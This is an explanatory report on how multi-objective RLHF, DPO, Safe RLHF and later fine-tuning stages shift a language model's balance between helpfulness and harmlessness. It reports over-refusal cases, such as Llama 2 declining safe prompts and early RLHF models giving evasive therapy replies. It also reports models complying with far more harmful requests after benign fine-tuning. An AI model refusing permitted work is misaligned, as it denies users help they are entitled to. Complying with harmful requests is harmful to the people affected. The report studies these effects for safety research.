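# Does the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness survive a change of training stage?

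## The two objectives, the training stages and how drift is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. They train the model in stages, each with its own data and objective. Each stage after the first starts from the weights the previous stage produced.

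Developers usually want a public model to be both helpful and harmless. Helpfulness is how well the model does what the user legitimately wants. Harmlessness, which many papers call safety, is how well it avoids causing or assisting harm. The two sometimes conflict, and one stage of training often determines the balance between them. Later stages may optimise something else, such as correct answers to mathematics problems or the house style of a company's help desk. Because these stages adjust the same weights, they may also shift the balance without anyone intending it.

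### What each stage optimises

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, typically trillions of tokens of text. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, points out that this is a different objective from following "the user's instructions helpfully and safely". Later stages therefore start from a model that has skills and knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, but at most a tendency towards one way of treating requests.

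Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model in the same way as pretraining, but on example answers of the kind an assistant should give. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage. SFT datasets have since grown much larger. The pipeline in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the recipe of the open Olmo 3 models, has 2.1 million examples. The resulting model answers as an assistant does, and it declines some requests if the examples contain refusals.

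Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. The gap between two scores determines the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other, and a gap of 1 means a preference about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Developers often weigh helpfulness against harmlessness at this stage, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported early on, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the two objectives often conflict.

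Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one can train a model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

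Many pipelines now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model for results that can be checked, such as a correct answer or code that passes a test. These checks don't measure how the model treats dangerous requests, but developers can add other training material. For example, Anthropic included separate harmlessness exercises in the reinforcement learning of its Claude 4 models. Nearly all of these exercises were chats in which the model had no software tools.

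After a model is released, organisations may train it further for a particular job, usually by supervised fine-tuning on their own examples. This is called benign fine-tuning when the data contain nothing harmful. It optimises performance on the job, and the resulting model keeps whatever earlier behaviour the training did not change. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) uses school mathematics problems, science questions and yes-or-no reading comprehension to stand in for such jobs.

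The order of training stages varies between models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models of that name, divides base-model training into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows two other open models stage by stage. OLMo 2 goes from supervised fine-tuning to DPO and ends with RLVR. Apertus 1.5 puts reinforcement learning before DPO and ends with an alignment stage, which is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend. If the last stage has an outsized influence on behaviour, these two sequences could produce quite different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness.

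### What holds a new stage near the old model

Only the weights carry over from one training stage to the next. The new stage doesn't use the earlier examples or the earlier reward unless the developer includes them again, so anything that preserves the old behaviour has to come from the new stage itself.

RLHF does include such a restraint. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the stage, called the reference model, and subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model in training moves its probabilities away from that copy's. This is the KL penalty, named after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure of distance. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of 1 in 100 and the model in training gives it 4 in 100, the penalty for that answer is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4, times a strength setting, β. Training averages the penalty over the answers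 that the new model produces. The best model under this rule is the reference model with probability shifted towards high-reward answers, and a larger β makes the shift smaller. DPO includes the same restraint by comparing the new model's probabilities for both answers in each pair with the reference model's.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers that the reward model can score accurately and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. Neither purpose is to guard harmlessness. The penalty also applies only to prompts that the stage uses, so if those are all mathematics problems, a change in how the model treats a request for malware does not increase the penalty. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually has no such term.

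Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual low-compute way to fine-tune, limits the form of the change to a model's weights but not how far its answers may move. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, or adapter. Beside each chosen table of weights, it places the product of two much thinner tables. This product starts at zero, so training begins at the old model, and it can be added into the original weights at the end. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trained values by a factor of up to 10,000. A small adapter can still alter behaviour a great deal.

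### Where the two objectives conflict

Helpfulness and harmlessness don't conflict on most requests. Translating a paragraph, for example, helps the user and harms no one. But they do conflict when a user asks for help with a bank robbery, if helpfulness means doing whatever the user asks. Ouyang and colleagues encountered this conflict, and their raters put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

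Counting only what the user *legitimately* wants removes part of the conflict, because refusing the robber is then not unhelpful. The model must still tell legitimate requests from harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs safe and unsafe prompts that share a dangerous word but differ in meaning, such as killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) and killing a person. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. Asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, it declined to give advice on harming people "whether in a video game or in real life". Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words.

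A better model can stop making that kind of mistake, but other cases are harder. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small-shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could send the same message. A model more inclined to refuse will thwart more thieves but also turn away more shopkeepers, and reading the message more closely can't completely remove that tradeoff. So a change to a model can affect how inclined it is to refuse, how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones, or both.

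### Two rates, and the tests behind them

The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests, usually ones that look risky, that a model refuses. A worthless model can score perfectly on either one, since a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero and a model that agrees to everything has an over-refusal rate of zero.

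A common test for the first rate is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, ranging from cybercrime to chemical weapons to harassment. It was built to compare attack methods, but fine-tuning studies often send its requests unmodified. Tests for over-refusal include XSTest, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 safe prompts. Cui and colleagues made OR-Bench by having a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones and three other models vote to remove any that were still harmful. OR-Bench also has 600 harmful prompts and a hard subset of about 1,000 safe ones, chosen because several leading models had refused them.

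Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found that Meta's Llama-3-8B refused 4.8% of the safe XSTest prompts and 72.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Because of how the prompts were selected, neither figure is the share of real users the model turns away. An over-refusal rate is useful mainly for comparing models on the same prompts.

Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer carries out a request. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a judge model sorts answers to harmful requests into refusals, deflections (such as a lecture or an answer to a safer question) and compliance, and only compliance counts as harmful. A second judge agreed with the first on 98.7% of about 32,000 answers.

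Agreement is not always that good. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered safety questions with a single letter, and that the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these letters as unsafe. The fine-tuning had damaged the models' ability to answer at all, but Llama Guard's scores made this look like a loss of harmlessness. A rise in harmful compliance after narrow fine-tuning is therefore somewhat suspect until someone has read the answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum answer length could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% under some older scoring methods, which is a good reason not to compare rates across papers.

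### The balance and the trade-off curve

A model's two rates together show its balance, meaning how helpful and how harmless it is. Over-refusal is only one part of helpfulness, since a model can also agree to help and do the job badly. The trade-off curve is the set of best combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness that a given training method can reach. Adding more refusals to the training data moves the model along this curve, while reaching combinations beyond it requires a better method.

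Take an invented model that starts at 5% harmful compliance and 40% over-refusal. Suppose its developers could have used the same method with a different mix of data and got 35% and 10% instead, so that both points lie on the curve. A later training stage then changes the model in one of these ways:

| Outcome of the later stage | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 40% |
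| Movement along the trade-off | 35% | 10% |
| Plain loss | 35% | 40% |
| Gain | 5% | 10% |

A study that measures only harmful compliance will report a rise from 5% to 35% whether the model moved along the trade-off or suffered a plain loss. A model that moved along the trade-off is less inclined to refuse, so its users get more help with harmless requests, and the developer may be able to move it back. After a plain loss, the model does worse on harmful requests and no better on harmless ones. Measuring only over-refusal is just as bad, because it falls from 40% to 10% both when the model moves along the trade-off and when it improves on harmless requests without complying with more harmful ones.

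Real models show the pattern less clearly. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three ordinary tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Averaged over three orderings of the tasks, harmful compliance on HarmBench rose from 5.8% to 38.3%, while over-refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 72.4% to 11.1%. That looks like movement along a trade-off, but over-refusal on XSTest fell only from 4.8% to 3.5%, so on that test alone the change would have looked close to a plain loss. OR-Bench is the better guide here because a rate that starts at 4.8% has almost no room to fall. Even so, two endpoints cannot show that the final model lies on the original trade-off curve. Perhaps the original method could have reached 11% over-refusal with 15% harmful compliance, in which case fine-tuning both shifted the balance and worsened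 the trade-off.

Changes to training can also improve the balance. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) removed the explicit refusal from the example answers used in safety training and kept the explanation of why the request is a problem. The resulting models refused fewer harmless requests, and their compliance with harmful ones did not rise consistently across four further safety tests.

Comparisons across released models conflict on how tight the trade-off is. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both (0.80% over-refusal and 0.16% harmful compliance), while Airavata-7B had much higher rates of both (40.70% and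 11.70%). The two studies used different models and partly different prompts, which may explain much of the gap. Neither correlation measures how much of one objective a single model would have to give up to improve on the other, because models from different developers have different trade-off curves.

A more direct test changes one model and measures its refusal rates on both harmful and safe prompts. Cui and colleagues did this without any training, by adding an instruction to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5-turbo then refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and about 55% more of the safe ones. Mistral-large refused about 20% more of the harmful prompts but only about 10% more of the safe ones.

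Whether the balance survives a change of training stage is therefore three questions. Measuring both rates before and after the later stage shows whether a model keeps the same balance. Keeping the same balance is not always desirable. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that Mistral-7B already complied with 52.1% of harmful requests before they fine-tuned it, so a method that preserved its behaviour perfectly would preserve that compliance too. Testing whether the order of stages matters requires running the same stages in both orders and comparing the resulting models. Testing whether improving on one objective still worsens the other requires several models after the later stage, trained to different balances, so that their rates trace out the new curve. A single before-and-after pair can show that the balance moved, but not whether the trade-off itself changed.

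## How multi-objective RLHF strikes the balance within one stage

Reinforcement learning needs one score per answer, but helpfulness and harmlessness are separate objectives. Multi-objective RLHF methods combine them. Depending on the method, developers set the balance through the mix of training data, a fixed weight, a limit on harm, or a blend of finished models.

### Two datasets and one reward model

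Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, mostly with 52 billion weights, and saw two possible answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the better answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* answer, which the researchers treated as the worse one in training. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers trained a single reward model on both datasets and then trained the language model against it.

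This method has no explicit weight, so the balance depends on the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, in mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Reward models trained on only one kind scored far below the 50% expected by chance on the other, so they must have systematically preferred the answers that people had rejected. Training on both kinds largely fixed this, especially in large models. Multiplying the harmlessness part of the training loss by ten cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, and can then apply a different standard to each.

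Early versions of the language models trained against these rewards gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, for example recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the top of the range found in the human data, while their helpfulness scores could still improve. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness. They suggested, plausibly, that this happened because a reply like "I can't answer that" gets nearly the maximum score on a provocative prompt, and learning when to give it is easier than learning to be useful.

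The data collection method made this worse. Crowdworkers always continued the conversation with the more harmful answer, so later turns contained few examples of a difficult request handled well, such as a thoughtful refusal that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it. The model learned what to avoid but had little chance to learn this kind of refusal. Bai and colleagues called a model that could refuse this way a "hostage negotiator".

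Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly repaired the balance. The balance therefore depends on the prompts as well as the reward.

The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in these models came almost entirely from the reward, and the KL penalty contributed little. Bai and colleagues, who thought the penalty might be unnecessary, set its strength to 0.001. The KL divergence from the starting model typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward. A gap of 0.1 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 52.5% of the time.

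Bai and colleagues also applied their training to models already fine-tuned on Python code, and the larger ones became slightly better at programming. This is encouraging evidence that harmlessness can be combined with a specialised skill, but it doesn't show what happens when the code training comes after the harmlessness training.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to eliminate the evasive answers by replacing the human harmlessness data. They began with a model trained by RLHF on helpfulness data alone. For each of about 183,000 provocative prompts, the model wrote an answer, then went through four rounds of criticising it according to one of 16 written principles and rewriting it. In one example, the model first named an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then in its revision called this an invasion of privacy and advised against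 it.

The researchers next used supervised fine-tuning to train a pretrained model on the revised answers. To preserve helpfulness, they added the helpful-only model's answers to about 135,000 ordinary prompts. The helpful-only model contributed only text, not its weights, so Constitutional AI doesn't train a model to be helpful and then train the same weights to be harmless.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, also used both kinds of data. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to the provocative prompts, and another language model judged which answer in each pair better fitted a principle. The researchers then trained one reward model on the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which made up 57% of the mixture, and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by humans.

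Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback for both objectives. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Bai and colleagues this time told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the older human data had probably rewarded evasiveness. Still, the new models were almost never evasive, which suggests that part of the earlier trade-off came from how people had labelled the data.

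The balance kept shifting during reinforcement learning even when the reward was held constant. The helpful-only model became more harmful over time, probably because it assisted more readily with dangerous tasks. Over-training could also make the constitutional models scold users or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The balance therefore depends partly on when developers stop the stage.

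OpenAI later changed the reward itself to discourage blanket refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and gives credit for indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safer alternative. OpenAI used this training for GPT-5. Compared with the earlier model o3, GPT-5 was safer on requests that could have benign or harmful purposes, and substantially more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but controlled experiments also favoured the new training.

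### A fixed weight

A more explicit method trains two separate scoring models and adds up their scores. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, call the helpfulness score the reward, R, and the harmfulness score the cost, C. A fixed weight ν (the Greek letter nu) combines them:

combined score = R − ν × C

Suppose a detailed answer to the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while a vaguer answer has a reward of 1.5 and a cost of −2. If ν is the weight on cost, the detailed answer's combined score is 3 − ν and the vaguer one's is 1.5 + 2ν. The detailed answer scores higher when ν is below 0.5, and the vaguer one scores higher when ν is above 0.5. The weight sets how much reward a one-point reduction in cost is worth, so it affects which answer scores higher only when neither is better on both reward and cost. Training a separate model for each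 of several weights traces out the trade-off curve.

A weight ν is meaningful only for the two scoring models it was chosen for. If the developer retrains the cost model and its scores become twice as spread out, harm counts twice as heavily under the same ν.

The training algorithm can also distort the weighting between helpfulness and harmlessness. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, compares several answers to the same prompt and rescales their total scores to a standard spread. Suppose one answer earns a point for helpfulness and another earns nothing, so the totals are 1 and 0. If the better answer also earns a point for harmlessness, the totals become 2 and 0. After rescaling, both pairs of totals give the same training signal, so the extra point for harmlessness has no effect. *GDPO* (2026) analyses this problem and avoids it by rescaling each reward separately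 before adding them.

### A limit on harm and a moving multiplier

Safe RLHF replaces the fixed weight with a limit on harm. The developer sets the limit, and training optimizes the model for helpfulness within it.

The method needs separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers independently on each quality. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model and a cost model on the rankings. They also trained the cost model on the safety marks, so that its score is above zero for harmful answers and below zero for safe ones.

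Ideally no answer would ever have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ t

Here t is a threshold that the developer chooses. Limiting the average is weaker than limiting each answer, because many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones. Setting t below zero leaves some margin.

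To solve this problem, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for optimising under a limit. It is a number λ, never negative, that multiplies the amount by which the average cost exceeds the threshold. The quantity to maximise becomes

average R − λ × (average C − t)

At any given moment this is a weighted sum in which λ plays the part of ν. The difference is that training alternates between improving the language model and adjusting λ by the rule

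ln λ (new) = ln λ (old) + α × λ (old) × (average C − t)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose α is 0.04, λ is 1 and the threshold is −3. If the model's average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, and λ rises to about 1.08. If the average cost is −5, the model is safer than the limit requires, and λ falls to about 0.92. Harm therefore becomes more expensive while the model is over the limit and cheaper once it is within it, which discourages the kind of over-optimisation that produced the therapy replies.

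Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Each round used new human comparisons and new reward and cost models, and the second and third rounds added prompts on which the previous model had failed. The share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

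Both objectives improved together because Alpaca-7B started well inside the trade-off curve. It had had no preference training, so both had a lot of room to improve. The fresh data and new adversarial prompts presumably account for part of the improvement, but their effect can't be separated from the multiplier's in the three rounds. Dai and colleagues did not report an over-refusal rate, so it is hard to tell how the final model treats safe requests that look risky.

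A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed values of the weight ν, from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and values of 5 and above did the reverse. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, as judge, still found smaller improvements than with Safe RLHF.

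It is less clear why Safe RLHF won. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out the general problem, with fixed weights on some objectives and multipliers on others. If training could choose among all possible models, the problem would be concave in the model and linear in the multipliers. The best model under the limit would then also be the best model under a fixed weight equal to the final value of λ. In theory, then, Safe RLHF reaches the same trade-off curve as a weighted sum and finds the right point on it automatically. Its advantage in the experiment may have come from the gaps between the seven weights, or from changing the weight during training.

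*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this formulation as the standard constrained objective and reuses Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models. Other work has strengthened the limit. HC-RLHF, for example, requires high confidence that the model meets the limit, while Safe RLHF requires only that the estimated average cost meets it.

### Choosing the balance after training

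With a fixed weight, every new balance means another training run. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoid this by training one model for each reward from the same starting model and then averaging their weights, in the sense of the billions of numbers inside each network. With two models the result is

merged model = λ × first model + (1 − λ) × second model

where λ is now just a mixing proportion between 0 and 1. Two training runs give a whole range of models, and the developer can choose among them afterwards by testing a few proportions.

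Rame and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model stay close enough for averages of their weights to perform well. This is surprising because a network's output is not a simple function of its weights. Averaging fails for networks trained from scratch. In their language experiments with LLaMA-7B, the merged models scored at least as well on each reward as a linear interpolation between the two original models' scores.

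They also compared the merged models' curve with the curve from separate runs at different reward weights, measuring the area between each curve and an ideal point (smaller is better). On news summaries, merging scored 0.367 and separate runs scored 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. The two methods therefore performed about equally, though merging took far less training. But the language tests combined rewards such as a summary's completeness and factual accuracy, and none tested helpfulness against harmlessness.

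Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, did run that test. Their own method, MODPO, puts the weight inside the DPO loss and so needs no reinforcement learning. It trains on pairs of answers ranked for helpfulness and brings in harmlessness through a separate reward model. Let g be how far training has raised the probability of the more helpful answer relative to the other one, on a logarithmic scale. Let m be the first answer's harmlessness score minus the second's, and let w be the weight on helpfulness. The loss for the pair is

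−log σ( [βg − (1 − w) × m] / w )

where σ turns a score gap into a probability, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. When w is 1, this is ordinary DPO on helpfulness.

The effect of m is easiest to see at the start of training, when g is zero. If w = 0.5 and the more helpful answer is also more harmful, with m = −2, the loss starts with an 88% probability that the helpful answer is preferred. It therefore pushes the model towards that answer about half as strongly as ordinary DPO would. If the more helpful answer is instead safer, with m = 2, the push is about three and a half times as strong as in ordinary DPO.

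Zhou and colleagues trained models at six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset that ranks responses separately on each. MODPO's trade-off curve was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF, and each model took 4.0 hours of GPU time, compared with 13.8 for RLHF. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, while RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because refusing is an easy way to be harmless, so models learn it quickly through reinforcement learning.

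MODPO also consistently outperformed a version of rewarded soups that merged a DPO model trained for helpfulness with one trained for harmlessness. Merging may therefore reduce performance more when the objectives conflict this directly, although the evidence comes from a single dataset with automatic judges.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged. It applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer, by adjusting which text the model chooses. The balance lasts as long as the operator keeps running the adjustment.

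### What mixing does to a reward model

All of these methods depend on models that score answers, and those models can have trouble with two objectives. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on the human comparisons that Anthropic released from Bai and colleagues' work. They started with six small networks from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, the largest with 1.7 billion weights. They trained each network on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data and on both, using three random seeds for each.

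They then checked how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher. The results for four tests, averaged over the networks, are below. Guessing would score 50% on each.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard (ordinary helpfulness) | 96% | 16% | 94% |
| LLMBar Neighbor (adversarial helpfulness) | 23% | 74% | 21% |
| XSTest, prompts the model should refuse | 12% | 99% | 86% |
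| XSTest, prompts the model should answer | 91% | 6% | 64% |

On XSTest, the mixed reward model is a compromise. It scores 13 points lower than the harmlessness-only model on refusing harmful prompts, and 27 points lower than the helpfulness-only model on answering safe ones. A language model trained against it would get a fairly strong signal to refuse requests for help making bombs and a much weaker one to answer questions about killing Python processes.

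LLMBar pairs a correct answer with one that looks helpful but fails to follow the instruction. Surprisingly, the model trained only on harmlessness does far better on this test than the other two. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust against deceptive answers.

Another possible explanation is that the harmlessness-only model simply gives lower scores to answers that look eager and thorough. That would help it on LLMBar, where the more attractive answer is always wrong, and hurt it on AlpacaEval, where the more attractive answer is usually right. Its score of 16% on AlpacaEval Hard fits this explanation well. So do the two specialised models' LLMBar scores, which add up to about 98%, as they would if the models had opposite preferences. A model that had learned to recognise bad answers should do reasonably well on both tests.

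Tanwar and Atanasova also measured "retention", the share of cases the mixed model got right among those that at least one specialised model got right. It was 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. Part of this seemingly heavy loss comes from the measure. If two models guessed at random between two answers, at least one would be right in three quarters of cases, and a third random guesser would "retain" half of those.

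Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training data is a better measure of how much mixing hurts performance. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed version was about 6 points below the average of the two specialised versions at 135 million weights, 4 points below at 360 million, and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. This matches Bai and colleagues' finding that larger reward models handle the mixture better. The GPT-2 models don't show this trend, but the largest of them gave erratic results across seeds.

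Helpfulness and harmlessness rely on some of the same neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons most active on each kind of data. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to either objective lowered accuracy by about 1 point or less.

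The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed one. On harmlessness tests, the two sets of copied activity tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions, but on helpfulness tests they had almost no effect. The evidence for a conflict inside the shared neurons is therefore mostly about harmlessness, and it comes from reward models far smaller than those used to train current assistants.

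### What a later stage inherits

The data mixture, the weight and the multiplier are all part of the training objective, so they stop applying when the stage ends. The finished model's probabilities reflect the balance that training reached, but they don't store it as a separate setting that a later stage would read or enforce.

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues started the Lagrange multiplier at 1 in the first round, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third, instead of carrying its value over between rounds. They also retrained the reward and cost models each round and tightened the harm threshold from 0 to −3 after the first. Harmlessness lasted through all three rounds because each round imposed a limit on harm again.

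The earlier stage can still influence the later one through the reference model. In Safe RLHF, each round's KL penalty measures distance from the model that the previous round produced. This protects harmlessness less well than a limit on harm would, because the penalty applies to any shift away from the previous model, whether the shift makes the new model more harmless, harmlessly changes its style, or makes it newly willing to explain how to make a weapon.

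Merged models have a similar limitation. Training a merged model further changes its weights, so the original mixing proportion no longer describes it. A developer who has kept both original models can merge them again in a different proportion, but the new mixture will lack whatever the later stage added.

Losing the weight between the two objectives does not necessarily worsen the trade-off between them. If the model can still tell the shopkeeper from the thief, the developer could restore the balance fairly easily by bringing back some of the earlier harmlessness data or adding a new limit. Losing the weight matters most directly for methods such as stepwise alignment and sequential DPO, which deliberately train the two objectives in separate stages.

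## What theory predicts when a second stage follows the first

Training a model for harmlessness after helpfulness need not undo part of the first stage. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) proved that, in the ideal case, two stages with a KL penalty produce exactly the same model as training on both objectives at once, in either order. The same mathematics also predicts the effect of a third stage. Its conditions fit preference training fairly well but ordinary supervised fine-tuning badly, and three other theories offer possible explanations for why alignment is so fragile under supervised fine-tuning.

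### The best model under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training with a KL penalty maximises

average of [ r(y) − β × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where β is again the strength of the penalty and the average runs over the new model's answers. The best possible model is

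π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all answers y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this is the optimum, rearrange the formula to give the reward: r(y) = β × ln( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β × ln Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

β × ln Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π\*)

Training can't change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. DPO is based on the same formula.

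If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, training therefore multiplies its odds against the other by exp(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

### Two stages give the same model as one

Suppose the first stage trains on helpfulness, r, with penalty strength β, and reaches its optimum, π₁. The second stage trains on a safety score, g, which is higher for safer answers. It uses π₁ as its reference model and β/λ as its penalty strength. Applying the formula a second time gives

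π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) × exp( λ × g(y) / β )

where ∝ means "equal, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1". Now replace π₁ with its own formula. The product of two exponentials is the exponential of the sum, so

π₂(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( [ r(y) + λ × g(y) ] / β )

This is also the optimum for a single stage that trains on r + λg with the original reference model. Training on safety first would multiply by the same two factors in the opposite order.

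The number λ is the weight on safety. Wachi and colleagues show that with the right λ, this model is also the most helpful one that keeps average harm within a limit, which is the problem Safe RLHF addresses. This result requires that some model keep average harm strictly below the limit. A model that refuses everything risky would meet that condition.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model can comply with a harmful request, offer a safe alternative, or refuse. The reference model gives these answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their helpfulness scores are 2, 1 and 0, their safety scores are −3, 0 and 0, and β and λ are both 1. A helpfulness stage multiplies the three probabilities by 7.39, 2.72 and 1 before rescaling them. A safety stage multiplies the probability of complying by 0.05 and the other two by 1.

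| Model | Comply | Safe alternative | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After helpfulness | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| After helpfulness, then safety | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| After safety | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| After safety, then helpfulness | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| After both, then helpfulness again | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The two training orders produce very different intermediate models but the same final model. A third stage that rewards only helpfulness then raises the chance of compliance from 23% to 49%. Anyone measuring harmful compliance would conclude that the safety training had lost most of its effect.

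The safety training still has its full effect on the odds, though. Without the safety stage, two helpfulness stages would have made compliance about 22 times as likely as the safe alternative. With it, compliance is only 1.1 times as likely. The safety stage therefore still reduces the odds of compliance by its original factor of e³, or about 20. Another safety stage of the same strength would cut compliance to about 5% and raise the safe alternative to 84%.

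After three stages, the model is identical to one trained in a single stage with twice the weight on helpfulness. The later stage has therefore moved the model along the trade-off curve, and the developer can move it back.

Each stage's KL penalty measures only the distance from the previous stage's model, not the total distance moved, so small shifts can add up. Two more helpfulness stages would make compliance about eight times as likely as the safe alternative.

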